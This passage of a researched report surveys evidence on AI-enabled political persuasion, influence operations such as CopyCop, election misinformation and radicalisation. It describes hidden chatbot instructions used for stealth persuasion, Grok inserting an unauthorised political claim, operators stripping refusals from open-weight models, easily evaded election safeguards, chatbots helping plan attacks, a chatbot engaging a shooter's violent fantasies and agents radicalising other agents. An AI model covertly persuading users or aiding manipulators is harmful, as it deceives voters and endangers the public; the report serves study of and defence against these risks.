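A chatbot that disagreed with people also seemed to reduce the gap by about 3 points, but this result disappeared when Kim and colleagues included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The researchers had told the chatbot to stay civil, so the experiment cannot show how a hostile one would have affected the gap.

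Most of these improvements faded quickly. In a follow-up by Lira Luttges and colleagues with 1,104 Democrats, the effect on warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05 within a week and was no longer statistically significant. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the differences in warmth had disappeared after a month. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants only the day after the experiment ended, so the coldness caused by a week of hostile posts may fade just as fast unless people keep seeing such posts.

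## Political manipulation outside the laboratory

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, someone who wants to sway an election must reach people, hold their attention and seem genuine before changing any views or votes. Language models make only some of this work cheaper.

### After the text is written

| Step | What language models make cheaper | What remains difficult |
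|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | Posts in many languages and in any quantity | Gaining followers, or paying for adverts |
| Holding attention | Trying out many versions | Most people's limited interest in politics |
| Seeming genuine | Fluent text, invented people, profile pictures | Keeping accounts running without being caught |
| Changing a view or a vote | Arguments full of facts, replies to objections | Getting people to stay for a long conversation |

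Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is the "easy" part and getting their attention is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the price of reaching people, so the saving is only 25% to 52% even though the text itself costs almost nothing.

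A simple formula shows why reach matters as much as persuasive skill:

people persuaded = people reached × share who read the text × share of readers who change their minds.

If a post reaches 100,000 people, 5% read it and 2% of those readers change their minds, it persuades 100 people. A better writer might double that 2% and persuade 200. The gain would disappear if the post came from an account that reached half as many people.

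### Voters before three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran the experiments closest to a real campaign and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai explain that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model before the US presidential election. The model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told it to stay respectful and factual and to adapt its arguments to the person's political preferences. They ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts vote about legalising psychedelic drugs and before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

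In all three countries, the conversations moved people towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Simon notes that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video adverts do, and that they persuaded people mostly through relevant facts and evidence.

This comparison is per person, so it leaves out how many people an advert can reach. A campaign can show a video to millions of people who never asked for it, while a conversation works only if the voter agrees to have one. Participants in these experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

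### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Whoever made the change, the episode showed that someone who controls a popular chatbot's instructions can put a political claim in front of many users without retraining the model. Users noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with what they had asked.

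A subtler owner might wait until the conversation offered an opening. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in the most realistic experiment on AI persuasion so far. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

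- A control group used the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks.
- A "stealth" group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation.
- A "single-shot" group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

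The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it can come up in everyday talk about jobs and money. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
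| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers used a one-sided test, which tests only for a shift in the expected direction. The one-point change in support could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues compare the shift to the small effect of campaign adverts on how much people like a candidate.

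One reason for the weak result is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave everyone in the experiment an economic news story and suggested some economic topics for conversation, but 40% of the stealth group still never encountered the subject.

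Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who heard the argument, the average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would offer more openings did hear the argument more than twice as often as those who offered few, but they were no more persuaded. A passing mention may simply be too short. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one.

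The timing of the surveys also widened the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many people in the stealth group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to make the argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who saw it was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. A fairer comparison would therefore probably give a gap smaller than tenfold. However, this subgroup was not random, because it depended on what people chose to talk about.

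The stealth group rated even this cautious chatbot as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not use it noticeably less during the experiment. An owner who pushed harder might persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

The results provide little evidence about political comments on social media. Velez and colleagues did not test floods of comments, fake accounts or provocative text, and they steered the models with instructions rather than fine-tuning them to persuade. The main obstacle they found also matters less on a political forum, because people who open a political thread have already chosen to read about politics.

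### An operation that ran its own models

CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, is the clearest public case of an influence operation using altered open-weight models. It runs websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties or fact-checkers. The security company Recorded Future counted more than 300 sites that the network created in 2025, including sites aimed at France, Germany, the United States and Canada (*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, 2025).

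Recorded Future believes the network used versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that other people had modified so that the models would not refuse requests. The operators ran these on their own servers, reportedly with money from Russian military intelligence. The exact model is uncertain. Part of the evidence is a note the model left in an article, giving January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, and models are often wrong about their cutoffs. The evidence that the operators ran models locally is stronger. John Mark Dougan, who is believed to run the sites, claimed this in an interview with French media and showed software for running models locally.

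At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were poor at promoting Russian news, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. Recorded Future does not report that he received the articles or finished the training. CopyCop is therefore evidence that propagandists use models with their refusals removed and want to train them on partisan text, but not that such training has worked.

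Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, examined what the network published in French. They compared 2,646 articles from 84 of its sites with 2,385 newspaper articles on similar subjects:

| Measure | CopyCop articles | Newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences containing a quotation | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
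| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | about 10% | 2.5% |

The CopyCop articles were also more negative and, according to one of the team's classifiers, grew more so towards the end. They are ordinary news stories rewritten with an alarming political conclusion added, which is a different style from ragebait on a forum.

The team found stray text from a model, such as remarks about its instructions, on 50 of the 84 sites. One article contained a checklist showing that the operators had asked for particular political criticisms. At least some of the slant therefore came from prompting, as it did in experiments that gave models partisan personas.

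To identify the models, the researchers had seven candidates rewrite the articles, assuming that a language model changes machine-written text less than human text. They found evidence that CopyCop had used Llama 3, but also evidence for models from the French company Mistral, so it may have used several.

Recorded Future suggests that removing the refusals also weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, which would help explain why the network published so many stray notes. Cima and colleagues saw a similar loss when they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on Reddit comments.

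Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact "significant" because the network's stories often attract high engagement and have sometimes entered mainstream political debate. But the stories that spread are mainly fake interviews, deepfakes and invented investigations that pro-Russian influencers promote. The rewritten news serves mostly to make the websites look real. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. Recorded Future did not measure whether readers' opinions changed.

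### China's local models and a provoked dissident

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with reports on "cyber special operations". According to these reports, one province had 300 people working on influence operations and had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on its own equipment. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing in the user's reports shows that anyone had fine-tuned the models.

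The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead. A few weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign reached almost nobody. OpenAI found videos with single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed image on one art site had 108 views.

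Across all its operations, the user's unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments, or about

150 / 50,000 = 0.3%.

Some of the unit's tactics did not need a large audience. The user described posting abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, to provoke him into arguing back, then filing thousands of complaints about what he wrote. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by the end of November 2025. It is unclear whether a model wrote any of the replies. Still, this is the clearest case in this section of operators deliberately using provocation, and they did so to silence one person. Persuasion experiments and polarisation surveys would not detect that kind of harm.

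### How far the posts travelled

Other operations used ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI a chance to trace their posts:

| Operation | What it published | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian Rybar network | Comments on X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one prompt |
| "Trolling Stone", linked to Russian speakers | Comments and articles defending a Russian arrested in Argentina | Usually under ten reactions on Facebook, but some articles in regional news outlets |
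| "No Bell", probably from Russia | Articles and posts about African politics | About 3,000 followers on one page, plus articles on African news sites |
| Two Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons on X | Little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute, a fake Russian think tank | Posts promoting a "sovereignty" index | Few views per post, and 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels |

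OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the two Chinese campaigns, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the fake institute. OpenAI rates operations on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays in one community, to 6. "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" reached the low end of category 4 because real news outlets published their articles. The other operations scored between 1 and 3.

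The "Fish Food" posts come close to a natural experiment on what makes a post spread. A single prompt produced seven posts, and six accounts on X each published one. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its post, while an account with 827 followers got 57. The posts' wording also varied, so the comparison isn't perfect, but OpenAI reasonably concludes that follower count mattered more than the text.

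These figures describe reach, not changes in opinion. They also come from companies with an interest in how readers interpret them. OpenAI has reason to stress that it caught operations early, while Recorded Future sells threat intelligence. OpenAI can see inside an operation only if the operation uses its models, so its reports will miss most of what people write with retrained open-weight models.

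### The 2026 US midterms

A few weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Russia had been more aggressive online than China or Iran. Her sources, independent researchers and people familiar with US intelligence, feared that foreign operators would use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, but it was not clear that anyone was doing so.

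On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. Such repetition could make it easier for a fake to seem genuine, because people who distrust an anonymous account may trust their search assistant.

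Chatbots also shaped election information without outside manipulation. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days of the campaign, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. Two AI judges rated the answers 0.10 standard deviations closer to the user's own party when memory was on. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary, and the researchers did not measure the answers' effect on voters.

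Few people seem to ask language models for voting advice. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. No published study seems to have measured whether machine-written text changed any votes in the midterms.

### Whether the effects will stay small

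The evidence so far mostly supports Simon's view that persuasive machines will have less influence than their laboratory results suggest. In 2024, when OpenAI first reported on covert operations that used its models, the company's investigator Ben Nimmo said that the operators still had trouble fooling people despite the new technology (Michigan Public, 2024). Two years and several generations of models later, most of the operations OpenAI describes still get little response.

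The opposing argument is that a manipulator who can write without limit does not need a high success rate. About 2,600 posts with 57 views each would get as many views as the most successful "Fish Food" post. If 0.3% of posts succeed, ten times as many posts should produce ten times as many successes. But this holds only if the extra posts reach new readers and the accounts stay online. Platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within days, by the operators' own count.

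Better coordination could help accounts last longer. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns, describes the danger as accounts that look unrelated when investigators check them one at a time but are coordinated across the whole system. Investigators could spot older bots by their repeated text, but a language model can write every post differently. Classifiers that detect machine-written text would not help much, since they do little better than guessing when they have not been trained on output from the fine-tuned model. The simulation shows how such a campaign could work, but it is not evidence that one has succeeded.

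Posting in large volumes is more worrying when the posts are hostile than when they are meant to persuade. A text usually persuades only when someone is willing to follow its argument, and such moments were scarce in the field experiment. A hostile post can affect someone who only glances at it. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a week of extra hostile posts made people colder towards the other party. An operation that could get as many posts into people's feeds might deepen dislike without changing any votes, though none of the documented operations is known to have done this.

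Small effects on votes can matter too. If a hidden campaign reached a third of the electorate and shifted 1% of those voters from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 0.7 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race. Velez and colleagues' estimate of one point is uncertain, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised subjects.

### Safeguards for retrained open models

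Most safeguards apply to the model, the account that publishes the text, or the person responsible. Retraining an open-weight model removes most of the safeguards that apply to the model.

| Safeguard | Model on a company's servers | Retrained open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules, refusals and bans | The company can enforce them, though imperfectly | The developer cannot see or stop the use |
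| Risk tests by the developer | Can continue after release | Useful mainly before the weights are public |
| Outside audits | Anyone can question the chatbot | Possible only if someone obtains the model |
| Action by social media platforms | Works | Works, because it targets accounts |
| Duty to label AI text | Binds people who obey the law | The same |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Applies | Applies, but the operator may be out of reach |

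People can evade usage rules even when a model runs on a company's own servers. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, tested six popular models before the midterms and found that their election safeguards were easy to get around. The rules still have some value, because a company can study the accounts it catches breaking them. OpenAI uncovered the fake think tank this way, although ChatGPT had written only its promotional posts. When operators run a model themselves, there is no account for a company to study. Olejnik makes this point about small models, which run on ordinary hardware and so reduce the risk of being detected or losing access.

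Developers' risk frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for, could in principle influence the decision to publish a model's weights, but they place little emphasis on persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would address the risk through other measures, such as usage rules. Usage rules stop being effective once a model's weights are published.

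Audits are a better defence against a chatbot's owner. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could ask it the same questions regularly and look for changes. The Princeton project runs tests through users' own accounts, which shows how audits can include personalised answers. Auditors have no such access to a private model that somebody uses to write comments under false names.

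Platforms can act regardless of which model wrote a comment, because they can look at how accounts behave, such as whether they appear together or promote the same links. Meta banned the pages used by "No Bell" and gave OpenAI the lead that started its investigation. But platforms cannot take down independent websites such as CopyCop's, which copy one another's content to survive removals. Sharing information matters here, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that cooperation between the US government, the states and industry had weakened before the midterms.

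In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. This duty covers fake accounts whether people or machines write their posts. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems, including open-source ones, that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. However, a prosecutor would have to show both the distortion and the harm, which would be difficult for a rude comment that shifts each reader's views by a fraction of a point.

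The AI Act also requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. As adopted in 2024, the law set this duty to begin in August 2026. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper or an open political campaign may well comply, but a covert operation has no reason to label its text because it depends on readers not knowing who wrote it. Others could add a label only after detecting the operation.

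## What is known about radicalisation

The influence operations described so far aimed to change votes, opinions and reputations. Researchers and police also worry that text from language models could help draw people into violent extremism. Tests of what models can write, experiments on people and records of real attacks each provide evidence on a different part of this risk, so strong evidence of one kind cannot make up for a lack of another.

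### From grievance to violence

Radicalisation is the process by which someone becomes increasingly committed to violent extremism. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, take their definition from Denmark's security service. It describes a person in search of meaning who questions the existing order, adopts a one-sided worldview, builds an identity around it, feels responsible for changing things and becomes willing to use violence. Text could matter at each of four broad steps:

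| Step | How text might contribute |
|---|---|
| Grievance | Blaming a particular group for a real or imagined wrong |
| Group identity | Repeating a story in which "we" are under attack |
| Contact with a movement | Making a small movement look large, or answering a newcomer's questions |
| Acceptance of violence | Presenting violence as normal or justified |

People do not always take these steps in order. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), an annual assessment by the EU's police agency, describes young suspects with only a superficial grasp of any ideology, and others drawn to violence for its own sake. It also describes how borderline posts can be an easy entry point, from which some of the people who show an interest move on to private networks that share openly terrorist material. Ragebait and hostile political comments would belong, at most,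 at the beginning of that route.

Extreme opinions, support for violence and violent acts are different. For example, one person might want to abolish parliament, a second person might think it would be right to burn the building down, and a third might set out to do it. Surveys can detect the first two but seldom the third. Making people's opinions more extreme in an experiment therefore does not show that they support violence, and someone who endorses violence in a questionnaire may never act on it.

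### What models can write

In 2019, researchers at McGuffie and Newhouse's centre needed 10 to 12 hours of fine-tuning to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write convincing extremist manifestos. Everything the fine-tuned model wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3, its successor, could imitate manifestos, forum threads and question-and-answer pages when its prompt included a few examples.

McGuffie and Newhouse judged the text themselves, looking for features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement. They did not test the text on readers, but recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe such text. They also thought that extremists' distrust of outsiders might make the text less effective.

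Models can write this way without fine-tuning partly because their pretraining data includes extremist text. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) examined 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of training text. One model flagged 195 of them as extremist under the UK government's definition, and a second model confirmed 150, or 0.075% of the sample. The paper estimates that Dolma as a whole contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech.

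The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because the models may have missed some documents, but it also includes false alarms. When Mattheis, an expert on extremism, read 30 confirmed documents found with three definitions, 10 contained extremist narratives and six others contained hate speech but no extremist narratives. Four of the 30 were news articles.

Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025), in *XGUARD*, tested how often six small open-weight models produced extremist content in response to 3,840 requests. They also tried two defences on five of the models, supervised fine-tuning on safer replies and safety instructions in the prompt. These are the shares of requests that produced extremist content:

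| Model | No defence | After safety fine-tuning | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 97% | 74% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83% | 68% | 44% |
| Vicuna | 75% | 77% | 71% |
| Mistral | 71% | 76% | 66% |
| LLaMA 2 | 58% | 95% | 73% |
| LLaMA 3 | 3% | – | – |

The models were all similar in size, so size does not explain the differences between them. Safety fine-tuning made three of the five models worse. For the training examples, the researchers kept replies they rated as lower risk, so LLaMA 2 may have learned to answer requests it had refused before.

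These rates do not show how often the models wrote dangerous propaganda. Many replies from Gemma and DeepSeek expressed sympathy for extremist views without promoting violence, which Abishethvarman and colleagues treat as free expression. The requests also came from templates, and LLaMA 3 was the detector for its own replies as well as those of the other models.

Several newer tests measure whether models give practical help with attacks. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models in 2026, and around a third of the responses gave usable help. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported this as a third of chatbots rather than a third of responses. In a later round, three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist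 operations*. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

A person who asks for such help has usually accepted violence already, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a model could lead someone to accept it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with prompts that represent different phases of radicalisation, but it rates the chatbots' responses, not their effects on people.

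### What chatbots do to belief in conspiracy theories

The most closely related experiments on people concern conspiracy theories, which some extremist groups use to turn people against democratic institutions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

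| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In 62.5% of the conversations in which GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote a theory, it argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. The other three newer models usually followed their instructions, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in favour of the theories were false.

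Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the increase in belief in the theory by about 60%, partly because the model failed to argue for it in 15% of conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which checking each claim separately would not catch.

People's private beliefs changed more easily than their willingness to post about them. After a model argued against a conspiracy theory, the share of participants who would publicly post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a model argued for one, the increases in this share were small and not statistically significant. The posts were mock posts because the researchers thought it unethical to have people publish conspiracy theories.

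Nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected the false claims as soon as each participant had given their second rating. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief to 3.2 points below its starting level. This is reassuring for people who hear a rebuttal within minutes, but someone who takes a new belief to an extremist forum is more likely to hear it confirmed.

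There is more evidence about how long reductions last, but it is mixed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports on people who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, a conversation with a model within days of the event lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation.

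Two months after the Trump experiment, the treated group had about half the odds of saying that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden from most people. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a month later, found no effect on suspicions about a newer attack on a church (−0.5 points, confidence interval −3.3 to +2.4). General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, a result only just distinguishable from zero.

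The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, which averaged 12.1 after the conversations about the conspiracy and 12.0 after the unrelated ones. Participants' belief in a conspiracy averaged about 63 out of 100, so most of them suspected a conspiracy in a political killing without supporting violence. Weakening that belief did not change their support for violence, but support was already so low that it had little room to fall. The experiment does not show what would happen if a model tried to increase support.

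### The missing trial

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read AI-written extremist messages and then measured their support for violence. The closest is an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which added posts to people's feeds that could include support for political violence. But those posts came from real accounts, and the researchers measured feelings towards the other party.

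The main obstacle to such an experiment is ethical. Researchers would be trying to make people more willing to accept violence, which could harm others who never agreed to take part. An immediate correction would reduce the danger but also prevent them from measuring any lasting effect. It might also fail for a few participants, who could be the ones most at risk.

Violent acts are also too rare for an ordinary experiment. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would commit one within a year, and that reading a set of messages doubled this to two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need

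7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.00002) / 0.00001² ≈ 2.4 million people

in each group. Researchers can therefore only test earlier steps, such as belief or hostility, or try to move people in the safer direction.

### Extremist groups and attackers

Europol reports that in 2025 extremists used chatbots to help with recruitment, write and share propaganda, and do preliminary research for attacks. Much of the AI-generated material was hate speech or other "awful but lawful" content, because it is hard to get most AI tools to produce anything illegal. Europol does not estimate how many people this material recruited.

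Some groups organise their use of chatbots. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in West Africa. According to ADF Magazine, she found that Boko Haram and a rival group had specialised units and internal training for AI, and used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes her as saying that Boko Haram's use "remains conventional". Her interviewees described chatbot use by people who had already joined, so their accounts don't cover how members became committed.

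The same is true of most recorded plots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, but its list also covers other mass violence. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, describes one case in which a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

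A school attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died, raises the question of whether a chatbot helped form the attacker's intention. A court filing alleges that ChatGPT engaged with the attacker's fantasies of mass violence in conversations over more than a year, according to the Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages with shooter before deadly Canada school attack* (2026). OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months before the attack but had not told the police, according to the Czech news site Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI* (2026).

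Even a complete record of such conversations would not establish that they caused an attack. Someone who already fantasises about violence may talk about it to a chatbot, just as others have written about it in diaries. The chatbot might have strengthened the fantasy, made no difference or delayed the attack, and nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it.

Counting cases doesn't solve this problem. If 70% of young adults use chatbots and chatbots have no effect, about 70% of young attackers will still have used one. Investigators also read attackers' messages, but rarely those of people who described similar fantasies and did nothing. A better study would compare attackers with people of the same age and background who had similar grievances, to test whether the attackers had used chatbots more, or differently, before they accepted violence.

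Experts disagree about how much to infer from the evidence so far. A commentary from GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, calls radicalisation by chatbot "exceedingly rare", but warns that an unstable person may take a model's flattery as confirmation of a violent fantasy. GNET (2025) also reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, fears that the popularity of romantic chatbots suggests terrorist ones could also find users. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that officials' usual tools for monitoring extremists cannot detect AI's role in most of the recent incidents, so public cases could understate the problem.

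Overall numbers are inconclusive too. Recorded terrorist attacks in the EU, including failed and foiled ones, fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while arrests rose from 449 to 486. Wars, policing and many other things affect both numbers, and Europol warns against judging the threat from these figures alone.

### AI agents that radicalised other AI agents

Some researchers have studied radicalisation using language models in place of people, to avoid putting people at risk. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, September 2026) used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy, the target, played a person, and the other tried to make that person's beliefs more extreme. The researchers based 3,309 personas on respondents to a US social survey. Each conversation lasted 30 turns, and every five turns the target answered questions about how important the belief was,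 how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war.

The influencer worked on a belief that already mattered to the target in the "resonance" condition, and on one that did not in the "persuasion" condition. Each condition had a control conversation about the same belief, with no attempt to radicalise the target.

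Both conditions made the target more extreme than its control on all six measures. The difference was always larger in the resonance condition, which reinforced an existing belief. The effect also spread to related beliefs. Flattery, emotional appeals and criticism of opponents all worked, but no tactic was best on every measure.

The beliefs show how far this is from human radicalisation. One important belief was that retirement improves people's quality of life, and an unimportant one was that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. A person who became more willing to go to war over either would be very unusual. A model can express that willingness because it is continuing a conversation that has grown more intense, and it has no life, friends or freedom to lose.

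The answers also depended on how the questions were worded. Rewording the question about war changed the results, probably because the new wording triggered the model's safety training. Some targets replied that they were neutral AIs without feelings or money, and a few agents confused a belief's supporters with its opponents. Seckin and colleagues state that the study is about the weaknesses of AI agents and that such agents are not models of humans. The study is more relevant to software that acts for a user, such as an assistant that another agent could talk into spending the user's money.

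### Whether fine-tuning adds to the risk

The most direct comparison is the first of the four conspiracy experiments, in which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to remove nearly all its safeguards. When it argued for a theory, this model raised belief by 13.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the standard model. The adjusted difference was 1.7 points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to +3.9, so a modest advantage is possible but not established. The fine-tuned model also made slightly more false claims for the theories (27% against 23%).

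Removing the safeguards made little difference because the standard model complied anyway. Both versions tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The result would probably differ for a model like GPT-5.2, which usually refused. If all the strongest models usually refused, someone who wanted conspiracy theories or extremist propaganda would have more reason to use an open-weight model and remove its refusals. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, discusses this problem, and the organisation points out that free tools can remove refusals.

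That risk comes from using fine-tuning to get around refusals. No experiment on people has tested the separate question of whether training on extremist text makes a model's messages more radicalising. GPT-2 needed such training to write a convincing manifesto, but GPT-3 did not. The groups and attackers in the cases above mostly used ordinary chatbots, although investigators would find it harder to notice a private model. The evidence so far therefore suggests that the main concern is access to any capable and compliant model, and that fine-tuning matters most when it stops a model from refusing.
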